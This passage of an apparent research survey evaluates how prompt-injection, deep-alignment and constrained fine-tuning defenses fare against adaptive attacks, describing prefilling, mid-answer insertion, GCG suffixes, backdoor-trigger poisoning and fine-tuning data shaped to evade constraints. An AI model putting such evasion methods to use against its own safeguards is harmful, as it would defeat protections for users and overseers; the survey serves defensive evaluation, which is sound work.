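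Without MELON, the search succeeded on all 80 scenarios. With MELON, the search still succeeded on about 61 by trial and error when the attacker didn't know about it, because feedback on each attempt partly substitutes for understanding the defense. Knowing about MELON raised that to about 76, removing most of the remaining protection.

Some of the gap between 1.27% and 76% comes from the setup. A fixed template reached 23% against MELON on the 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues chose, well above what Zhu and colleagues measured on the full benchmark. The search also had more access than MELON's threat model allows. Zhu and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot see the agent's inputs and outputs, while the search used the agent's responses as feedback. The result still counts against the defense, because an attacker who knows the design could build a copy of the agent and practice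 on that.

Other kinds of knowledge may matter less. Hofer and colleagues treat access to the model and knowledge of the user's exact task as separate dimensions. Their attacks written without knowing the task did at least as well as those tailored to it. But attacks developed on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, so being able to query the real target mattered a great deal.

### People against automated search

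On the 29 scenarios that the competition and the search had in common, people succeeded on 100% and the search on 69%. However, up to about 500 people tried each scenario, and it counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best reached 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The experiment is a good reason to include human attackers in an evaluation, but weaker evidence that a typical skilled person outperforms the search.

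Automated attackers have improved since then. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how OpenAI trained a model to attack other models while training those models to resist it. On scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks against GPT-5.1 than the human competitors had. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make it better than people in general, because people may discover kinds of attack that it would miss.

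Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the human attacks from the same competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. They then had 16 AI agents share notes while searching for injections, with up to 320 queries per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the agents broke 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% by the end. The planted instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, and Google's external defenses were off, so these rates don't measure real-world harm.

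Kurakin and colleagues tried three weaker Gemini models as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon, and none broke a single scenario within 150 queries. A tester with only those models would have reported an attack success rate of zero after an adaptive attack. The strength of an adaptive test now depends partly on which model wrote the attacks, so a result can go out of date when a better attacker model appears.

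### Objections to the worst-case attacker

Few real attackers have unlimited computing power. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a comparison of attacks and defenses, gives every attack in a category the same query budget, on the grounds that queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones risk detection. Wallace and colleagues likewise limit GPT-Red's queries and let it change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files.

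Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defense may rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but say that a day of work on a GPU cluster is far less difficulty than that. Their attacks also needed less computing power than their assumption suggests. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries to first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defense and the model.

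Limiting the attacker's budget makes sense for a model behind an API, but much less for one with open weights, where the vendor cannot count queries, notice suspicious ones or close an account. Any budget there has to be based on the attacker's own time and hardware.

A second objection is that a defense can be useful merely by making attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard lowered the search's attack success rate from 100% to 71% and raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46. It also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues agree that such filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case, and rare successes do more damage as models become more capable.

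Making attacks harder is a legitimate goal if the paper states it as one and measures the difficulty against an attacker who adapts to the defense. It also matters whether each attacker has to repeat the work. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can share the altered copy, and everyone who downloads it can use it without doing that work themselves.

The objection about resources is harder to answer, because an academic team can't hire hundreds of people to attack its defense. Nasr and colleagues suggest that developers spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, since they know it best, and release code that makes it easy for others to try. They urge companies to go further and run human tests in which the attackers know the details of the defense.

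Automation has not closed this gap. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. Kurakin and colleagues note that most developers of adaptive attackers withhold their code or models because they fear misuse. The only reproducible open-source attacker they found broke 2 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and their own method broke 6 within 25 queries.

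A small team can still narrow its robustness claim. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, claims robustness only to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. It also reports trying a published adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attack's score stayed at zero throughout, so the optimizer had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count these failed runs as evidence of robustness and leaves open whether the method resists adaptive attacks.

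Rando and colleagues also propose studying bounded problems that researchers can define formally, as image research did by capping pixel changes. They mention jailbreaks limited to prefixes of a fixed length as a possible example. For deep safety alignment, a natural problem of this kind is recovery from any forced opening up to a stated number of tokens. Passing such a test would not make a defense safe against every attacker, but other researchers could check the claim and refute it.

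### Defenses that have held up better

Later papers mostly accept the argument of Nasr and colleagues, and no one appears to have published a direct rebuttal. The better question is whether any defense has since survived a serious adaptive attack.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is one candidate among defenses that rely on training. Wallace and colleagues trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, then let GPT-Red attack it in scenarios held out from training. Fewer than 4% of those attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues had pointed out that adversarial training made image classifiers robust only when developers optimized new attacks during training, and training with GPT-Red is a version of that. However, GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks, and the same overlap made thermometer encoding look strong. When tested on held-out groups of previously successful attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between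 just over 50% and 89% of them. Wallace and colleagues say robustness is far from solved.

Defenses that put the check outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before delivery and had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. An attacker can't persuade the filter to make an exception, but the approach suits cases where developers can specify exactly what must not get out, which is far easier for a password than for harmful advice.

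Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks every tool call against fixed rules. Progent cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attack that does worse than fixed ones has probably missed something, as happened with ME-Net. The researchers describe their result as one small data point, from a weak model and a single handwritten attack template, and say a stronger, optimized attack has yet to be tried.

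Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out defenses in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed those actions. This design also prevents the agent from doing tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

None of this external protection helps with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can leave the protection out.

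## What prefix-recovery papers tested

Prefix recovery builds protection into a model's parameters, so downloaded copies have it too. Qi and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 to show that deeper alignment is feasible, and several later papers use their version as a baseline.

### Training a model to return to a refusal

The training data consists of 256 triplets, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Most of the requests came from an existing collection of people's attempts to get harmful answers from models. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusals, and a copy that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with such requests generated the harmful answers.

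Each time a triplet comes up, the training program draws a number $k$. Half the time $k$ is 0, and the model learns to refuse the request. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The program starts the model's answer with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learns to write the refusal from there. The cut can fall in the middle of a sentence, so the refusal may follow an unfinished instruction.

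The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim P_k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $D_H$ is the set of triplets, $P_k$ is the rule for drawing $k$, and $h_{\le k}$ is the harmful opening. The term with $r$ is large when the model gives the refusal a low probability after that opening. The term with $y'$ preserves ordinary behavior. Its data, $D_B$, pairs harmless requests with the original model's answers, so drifting from those answers increases the loss. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives ordinary answers four times the weight of refusals.

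The loss covers only the refusal, so it doesn't train the model to produce the harmful opening. Making a refusal more likely after $h_{\le k}$ also makes the rest of the harmful answer, $h_{>k}$, less likely.

Meta had not published the data or procedure for Llama-2's safety training, so the researchers could not include recovery examples from the start. They instead fine-tuned the finished chat model, an approach they call sub-optimal. This reduced ordinary performance only slightly. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding changed by at most 1.3 points.

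The training also raised the divergence from the base model at later positions in harmful answers. In the version published at ICLR 2025, Qi and colleagues caution that divergence shows only that two models differ, not that the difference is in a safe direction. Their evidence that the training improved safety therefore comes from the attacks.

### The original results

The attack figures are the same in the June 2024 preprint by Qi and colleagues and in the ICLR version. Each is an attack success rate (ASR) averaged over three runs.

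| Attack | Test requests | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
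| Varied decoding settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The decoding attack varies how randomly the model picks its tokens, collects one answer per setting and scores only the most harmful one, so it is a form of repeated sampling. The paper that introduced the attack tested it on MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests.

Prefix recovery nearly eliminated the prefilling attack, which it was built to stop. It helped less against the suffix attack, which still succeeded on almost one request in five. An appendix tests three published jailbreaks. Two had a success rate of 4% or less even against the original model. The third, Code Attack, disguises the request as a programming task, and its success rate fell only from 82.5% to 53.5%. Qi and colleagues say they did not intend their implementation to address every jailbreak.

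### The attacker in those tests

The tests gave the attacker extensive access. Prefilling requires control over the start of the answer, the decoding attack requires control over sampling, and GCG requires the weights. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The researchers left it empty for prefilling because that generally raises the ASR. For GCG they followed the attack's original setup and kept Llama-2's official system prompt, which stresses safety, although an attacker with the weights could delete it.

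The attacks were all off the shelf and used no knowledge of the defense, although the researchers did run a new GCG search against the defended model. GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its answer with agreement. This is usually enough against shallow alignment, because the model then carries on. Prefix recovery trains the model to refuse even after such an opening, so a suffix can produce the opening GCG optimizes for and still lead to a refusal. An attacker who had read the paper would look for an objective that accounts for the recovery training, but Qi and colleagues kept the standard one. The 19.0% success rate is for the standard attack, and an adapted version might succeed far more often.

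They describe the attack budget unusually clearly. They optimized each suffix for 500 steps on 50 harmful behaviors, repeated the search ten times because it sometimes fails to converge, and averaged the three most successful runs. Averaging is much better than reporting a single run, but the average is still lower than the success rate for an attacker who tries all ten suffixes on every request and needs only one to work.

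According to the appendix, the researchers took the openings from harmful answers written by a jailbroken Llama-2 for training and a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo for testing. The training requests also do not overlap with any of the test sets, so the model could not have passed by memorizing particular texts. The two sets of openings are still similar in kind, because each opening is the start of a direct answer from a model that the same team had fine-tuned to comply. Real attackers can write other kinds of opening, and Struppek and colleagues found that openings tailored to a model can succeed where generic ones fail.

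The main results used prefilled openings of at most 40 tokens, well within the training range of 1 to 100. In a more informative appendix experiment, Qi and colleagues trained further models on openings with a lower maximum length, then prefilled up to 160 tokens.

| Longest opening in training | ASR, 5 tokens | ASR, 20 tokens | ASR, 40 tokens | ASR, 80 tokens | ASR, 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
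| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Protection fades as the attacker's opening grows longer than those used in training. A model trained on openings of up to 5 tokens resisted 5-token openings well but lost more than half of its protection by 20 tokens. The model trained on openings of up to 100 tokens did well even at 160, but that was the only length tested beyond its training range, and it is less than twice the limit. The other models were tested on openings at least three times as long as any in their training.

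Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the recovered model on 100 harmful examples. Its ASR rose to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same fine-tuning, so the recovery training gave only limited protection against an attacker who can change the weights. The paper proposes a separate defense against fine-tuning, which constrains the first few output tokens.

The paper's conclusion acknowledges that the methods "may be subject to some future adaptive attacks", which fairly describes the evidence. The experiments support the paper's claims that alignment can go deeper and that depth helps against common attacks, but they do not show what happens when an attacker works around the recovery training.

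### Openings of hundreds of tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested much longer openings. Strong models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's API until it complied with every harmful request in four test sets. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers prefilled up to 2,500 tokens of these answers into other models and checked whether a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in the next 50 tokens.

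Zhang and colleagues' baselines included Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, both trained with Qi and colleagues' method. The average refusal rate after this training fell steadily with depth, to about 40% at 500 tokens. At that depth, Gemma-2-9B alone refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% without the training. Prefix recovery therefore still helped at five times the length of the longest opening in the original training, but it failed on roughly half the requests. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model that Zhang and colleagues describe as strongly deep-aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training only moves the point of failure deeper, which leads to a race between attackers and trainers.

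A model that does not refuse within its first fifty tokens may still refuse later or write something useless, so a refusal rate of 40% does not mean an attack success rate of 60%. These refusal rates therefore cannot be compared directly with the results of Qi and colleagues, who counted only answers that GPT-4 rated as maximally harmful.

An attacker who can supply 500 tokens of a harmful answer already has a good part of it, and the model that wrote those tokens could presumably write the rest. The attack therefore matters most when the target can provide information that the source of the opening cannot, such as when a weak jailbroken model writes the start and a stronger one fills in the difficult steps. Even if few attackers would use long openings, testing them shows whether a model learned to recognize harmful text in general or only to recover near the beginning.

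Zhang and colleagues' own defense does not change the weights. A chat model's input format includes a marker that announces the start of the assistant's answer, and safety training taught the model to decide at that point whether to refuse. The defense inserts the marker again partway through an answer, so the model makes that decision with the harmful text in view. In one version, the model writes up to 20 more tokens, and the system stops the answer if they contain a refusal. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500-token openings. The other version runs the simple classifier on activations at the inserted marker. It flagged close to 100% of harmful openings at every length up to 2,500 tokens.

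The paper's three stated threat models are long openings, adversarial prompts and fine-tuning. None includes an attacker who knows about the check and targets it. The fine-tuning tests also assume that the check keeps running after the attacker has changed the model. This assumption fits a company that sells fine-tuning through its own interface, but Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't fit a downloaded model, whose user can switch the check off.

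Their fine-tuning results expose another gap in the original tests, which measured the effect of harmless fine-tuning without prefilling. After 50 training steps on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate under 100-token openings fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made their model more resistant to harmless fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a summarization dataset, for example, its ASR on direct harmful requests was 2.1%, against 23.4% for the original model. Both results can be true if harmless fine-tuning leaves the first refusal in place but erases the ability to recover, although the difference between the models may also play a part.

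### Completing the training at later positions

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, start from the idea that safety training sends weaker signals to later parts of an answer and remains incomplete there. They look for tokens that the base model still favors more than the safety-trained model does. Most of these are punctuation, formatting and common words. Their method penalizes the 100 most base-favored tokens in harmful contexts and trains the model to imitate a "teacher" that exaggerates the difference between the safety-trained model and the base model.

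They tested prefilling with the standard openings from AdvBench, short phrases of agreement that the GCG attack uses as targets. Human raters judged the answers. The ASR fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. These openings are fixed and widely published, yet they still worked almost half the time against Qwen-2.5-7B.

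The AdvBench openings, which Bach and colleagues describe as the strongest adversarial conditions, succeeded 23.0% of the time on the undefended Llama-2 model. In Qi and colleagues' test of the same model, the first five tokens of a real harmful answer succeeded 42.1% of the time. The two teams used different requests and judges, but the gap suggests that the AdvBench openings were the weaker attack on that model.

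Bach and colleagues also tested Qi and colleagues' prefix-recovery method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both teams optimized GCG suffixes for 500 steps on 50 behaviors and measured success on AdvBench. Qi and colleagues reported an ASR of 19.0% for the method, and Bach and colleagues reported 1.6%. Much of the difference probably arises because Qi and colleagues averaged the best three of ten runs, while Bach and colleagues averaged all five of theirs. On the undefended model, Bach and colleagues' five runs had a mean ASR of 51.0% and a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so some searches evidently worked very well and others hardly at all. Attackers would keep the suffixes that worked, so the average over all runs understates the risk.

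*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* includes attacks that are more demanding in one respect, since three of them are optimized again for each defended model. One of the three is a random search over suffixes, which its inventors called adaptive, that tries 16 replacements in each of 80 rounds. Like GCG, it aims for an agreeable opening, so it adapts to the model's parameters but not to how the defense works. The paper uses GCG only as a transfer attack, with suffixes that were not optimized on the model under test, and the prefilled openings are 20 tokens long. The reported variance covers differences between training runs but not randomness in the attacks.

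### Harmful text in the middle of an answer

All these papers place the harmful text at the very start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues placed it later, because they had argued that a language model tends to continue whatever it has just written, wherever that text appears in the answer. They began the answer with part of a refusal, inserted a harmful passage at a random point and let the model continue. This attack requires the same access as ordinary prefilling.

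They retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat with a version of prefix recovery and compared the two placements.

| Length of harmful passage | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, passage at the start of the answer | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| ASR, passage after part of a refusal | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |

Moving a 25-token passage raised the ASR almost fivefold. Without recovery training, both attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the training still removed most of the risk. The absolute figures may understate how well the original method works, because Lyu and colleagues trained on openings of exactly 50 tokens instead of varying the length. Their model had an ASR of 13.2% at 75 tokens, while Qi and colleagues' model had 4.5% at 80. The gap between the two rows is therefore better evidence than the ASR in either row. The same gap appeared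 on Llama-3.1-8B, except at the longer lengths, where the ASR for openings at the start also rose sharply, from 4.2% at 50 tokens to 20.6% at 75.

Lyu and colleagues then trained a model to recover from inserted passages. For each example, their method tries 32 random positions and trains on the one where the model is most likely to continue the harmful text. On Llama-2, the ASR for insertions fell to between 2.7% and 5.9%. That test uses the kind of attack the model trained on, so it provides little evidence about other changes an attacker might make. On Gemma-2-9B, the new model resisted harmful openings less well than the prefix-recovery model, with an ASR of 13.8% to 29.2% against 7.1% to 22.6%.

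With reasoning models, an attacker can also put text in the reasoning that comes before the final answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies prefilled reasoning and finds that the reasoning and the final answer can differ in safety. A test that judges only one can therefore miss a failure in the other.

Independent re-tests broadly agree that prefix recovery works well against openings like those in its training and weakens when harmful text is longer or appears elsewhere in the answer. These tests are modestly adaptive, because the researchers chose attacks with the limits of the training in mind. Two of the teams, Zhang and colleagues and Bach and colleagues, also ran optimized searches such as GCG against prefix-recovery models, but these were published attacks that were not adapted to the recovery training. The success rates are therefore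 best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve. The researchers were also presenting their own defenses, so they had more reason to look for weaknesses in prefix recovery than in their own methods.

### What each paper assumed

| Paper | Access | Knowledge of the defense | Budget | How success was judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Prompts, start of the answer, decoding settings, gradients; fine-tuning tested separately | Not used | Openings of up to 40 tokens, or 160 in the appendix; 500 suffix steps, best 3 of 10 runs | GPT-4, top score only |
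| Zhang and colleagues | Prompts, start of the answer, gradients; fine-tuning with the check still running | Not used | Openings of up to 2,500 tokens | For prefilling, refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens |
| Bach and colleagues | Start of the answer; gradients on one model; harmless fine-tuning | Not used | Standard AdvBench openings; 500 suffix steps, average of 5 runs | Human raters, top score only |
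| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | Prompts, start of the answer, output probabilities | Not used, though three attacks optimized against each model | 20-token openings; random search of 80 rounds with 16 candidates each | GPT-4o-mini |
| Lyu and colleagues | Prompts, any part of the answer so far, gradients | Used in choosing the attack on prefix recovery; not used against their own method | Harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens, with no optimization of the passage | Share of harmful outputs |

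## Constrained fine-tuning and who runs the training

Recovery training changes a model before an attacker has access to it. Constrained fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues proposed in the same 2024 paper, instead changes the later fine-tuning, using a loss that limits changes to the early tokens that harmful data alters most.

### How the constraint works

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training answers and gives every token equal weight. The constrained loss compares each token's current probability with the one that the original aligned model gave it:

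$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is at position $t$. The gradient for each token equals the ordinary gradient times a multiplier, which Qi and colleagues call an adaptive weight:

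$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}},\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

When fine-tuning starts, the two models are identical, so $r_t$ and $w_t$ are both 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model, the multiplier shrinks toward zero and the data has less and less effect on that token.

Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. Suppose a harmful training answer contains a token that the aligned model gave a probability of 0.001. The table shows how the multiplier changes as training makes that token more likely.

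| Probability now | Ratio $r_t$ | Multiplier, token 1 | Multiplier, tokens 2–5 | Multiplier, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

Once a token's probability has grown tenfold, the token has almost no influence on training if it is in positions 2 to 5, but keeps 89% of its influence if it comes later in the answer. The multiplier on a token's influence never reaches zero, so the loss slows the drift without capping it. The loss also barely restricts tokens to which the aligned model already assigned a high probability. A token that started with a probability of 0.5 can at most double in probability, so its multiplier cannot fall below 0.4 even under the strictest setting. This helps explain how the model can still learn ordinary tasks, whose answers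 consist largely of high-probability tokens.

The limits need to differ across positions. When Qi and colleagues used the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR to 86.2%, about as high as with no constraint. The strict setting of 2 at every position held ASR to 0.5% but kept the model from learning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it solved 2.1% of the test problems, compared with 25.5% before fine-tuning.

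### The original results

Qi and colleagues ran three fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, Google's safety-trained model of similar size. The harmful-examples attack used 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, repeated 25 times. Identity shifting used 100 examples that train the model to identify as absolutely obedient. Backdoor poisoning mixed refusals with harmful answers to requests containing a trigger phrase, so that the model would misbehave only when the trigger was present. Before fine-tuning, neither model's attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 1.8%.

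| Attack | Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Backdoor, no trigger | 7.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The constraint had little effect on performance on harmless tasks. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models to summarize dialogues, write database queries and solve math problems. In five of the six cases, the constrained model scored within 1.6 points of the ordinary one. The exception was Llama-2 on math, where accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

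Part of the benefit came from warming up the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Every multiplier starts at 1, so the first few steps can damage the alignment before the limit takes effect. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, the constrained Llama-2 model's ASR rose from 4.6% to 29.1% under the harmful-examples attack and from 8.1% to 69.6% under identity shifting. Warm-up without the constraint did not stop the harmful-examples attack, which still reached an ASR of 89.4%.

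On harmless data, the warm-up mattered more than the constraint. After ordinary training on the dialogue summaries, Llama-2's attack success rate (ASR) was 23.4%. Adding only the warm-up lowered it to 3.8%, adding only the constraint left it at 23.1%, and adding both lowered it to 3.2%. The paper's main comparison is between ordinary training without warm-up and constrained training with it, which makes the constraint look responsible for a gain that came almost entirely from the warm-up. Against deliberate attacks, most of the protection came from the constraint.

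Qi and colleagues also applied the constraint to their recovery-trained model, but the combination was not consistently better than the constraint alone. For instance, its ASR was 5.2% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples.

### A service and a download

In all of these experiments, one party chose the loss, kept a copy of the aligned model for comparison and set the warm-up, while the attacker chose only the data. *Antibody* (2026), which presents another defense, describes the same arrangement, with the user's dataset as the attack surface and the provider in full control of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggest their loss as an extra layer of protection for production interfaces such as OpenAI's fine-tuning API. However, the abstract of their ICLR version states that the loss makes alignment "more persistent against fine-tuning attacks" without specifying who runs the fine-tuning.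 Both test models are open-weight, so a reader could easily take the result as a claim about downloaded models.

The assumption is reasonable for a fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads examples and later sends prompts to the resulting model but cannot edit the loss. The provider must still keep the fine-tuned weights private, because a customer who received them could continue training without the constraint. It must also measure drift from the original aligned model on every job. If it compared each new version only with the previous one, a customer could move the model a little further each time.

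Someone who downloads the model faces no constraint, because the constraint is part of the training procedure and leaves nothing in the weights that would limit later training. This attacker can run the ordinary loss without knowing that the defense exists, and the expected result is the paper's own baseline, an ASR of 88.9% for Llama-2 and 81.6% for Gemma. They can also use reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. *Token Buncher* (2025) found that, on Qwen and Ministral models, reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers made the models more willing to answer harmful requests than supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers did, and damaged their general abilities less.

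Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) generalize the point in *TAMPERBENCH*, a set of standard tests for open-weight models. They sort defenses into those that act before release, during fine-tuning or afterwards, and observe that the last two kinds "presuppose centralized control over fine-tuning". Only the first kind, which is meant to survive training that the attacker runs, can be built into the released weights.

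### What a customer can still change

A customer who cannot touch the loss still controls everything that the loss is applied to. Someone who knew about the constraint could vary:

- the number of harmful examples and their share of the data;
- the number of training passes, if the service lets customers choose it;
- the position of the harmful material within the training answers, since the limit is strict only for the first five tokens;
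- the conditions under which the model should misbehave, such as a trigger;
- the way they prompt the finished model, including prefilling its answers.

Qi and colleagues tested the trigger and, in the harmful-examples attack, the extreme case of entirely harmful data. They did not adapt any of the three attacks to the constraint, so these are off-the-shelf attacks despite the unusual access. They report only one training length for the harmful examples, 25 passes. The doubling test that Carlini and colleagues recommended for image attacks would be informative here because the multiplier shrinks without reaching zero, so longer training might still wear the protection down.

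*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) attributes a dataset that is 100% harmful to a malicious user and one that is less than 5% harmful to a careless user. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) varied the share of harmful data from 5% to 50% on Qwen-3.5-4B. The harm from undefended fine-tuning rose steadily with that share, so a defense tested only at a low share may look better than it is.

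### Later tests with the provider in control

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang et al., 2026) contains the broadest re-evaluation of constrained fine-tuning. It covers three models and two kinds of data. Some of the data were plain harmful examples, and the rest were ordinary math problems or dialogue summaries with harmful material inserted, so that the harmful part no longer sat at a predictable position in the answer. The table gives the ASR after ordinary fine-tuning, then after constrained fine-tuning. BeaverTails is another collection of harmful questions and answers.

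| Training data | Test requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful examples | HEx-PHI | 87.8% → 25.2% | 95.1% → 21.5% | 91.5% → 10.1% |
| Plain harmful examples | BeaverTails | 62.5% → 37.8% | 63.6% → 46.4% | 64.5% → 47.7% |
| Harmful material within math problems | HEx-PHI | 42.2% → 20.3% | 81.2% → 51.8% | 91.5% → 51.8% |
| Harmful material within math problems | BeaverTails | 37.7% → 22.1% | 54.5% → 48.7% | 59.7% → 50.7% |
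| Harmful material within summaries | HEx-PHI | 77.2% → 74.7% | 83.3% → 74.1% | 90.0% → 82.7% |

On Llama-2 and HEx-PHI, An and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 25.2% after constrained fine-tuning on plain harmful data, much higher than the 4.6% Qi and colleagues had measured. The warm-up is a likely reason, since Qi and colleagues measured 29.1% without it. The summarization results also fit this explanation: after constrained training on harmless summaries, An and colleagues found an ASR of 20.0%, close to the original 23.1% without warm-up and far from the 3.2% with it. Their figures may therefore understate how well the published method protects a model, and a provider that omits the warm-up could lose much of that protection.

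Warm-up is less likely to explain the bottom row, where the constraint lowered rates of 77% or more by 2.5 to 9.2 points. An and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fixed positions of the strict limit, which covers a few tokens at the start, while the harmful material was elsewhere. The choice of ordinary task also made a large difference. On Llama-2, mixing harmful material into math problems was less effective for the attacker than using plain harmful data, while mixing it into summaries was far more effective.

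In a backdoor version of the attack, constrained models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 64.2% to 80.8% when the trigger was present and below 1% when it was absent. A provider that tested them only with harmful requests that lacked the trigger would therefore not detect the backdoor.

An and colleagues did not design their data specifically against this loss. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) assumes an attacker who cannot see which defenses the provider uses, but its training data was prepared with the constraint in mind. That data reached ASRs of 95.8% to 99.1% on requests containing its trigger, against 2.5% to 16.4% for plain harmful data. The original 4.6% thus applies to a customer who uploads harmful examples without accounting for the defense, but Kerckhoffs's principle requires a claim about customers who design their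 data around it.

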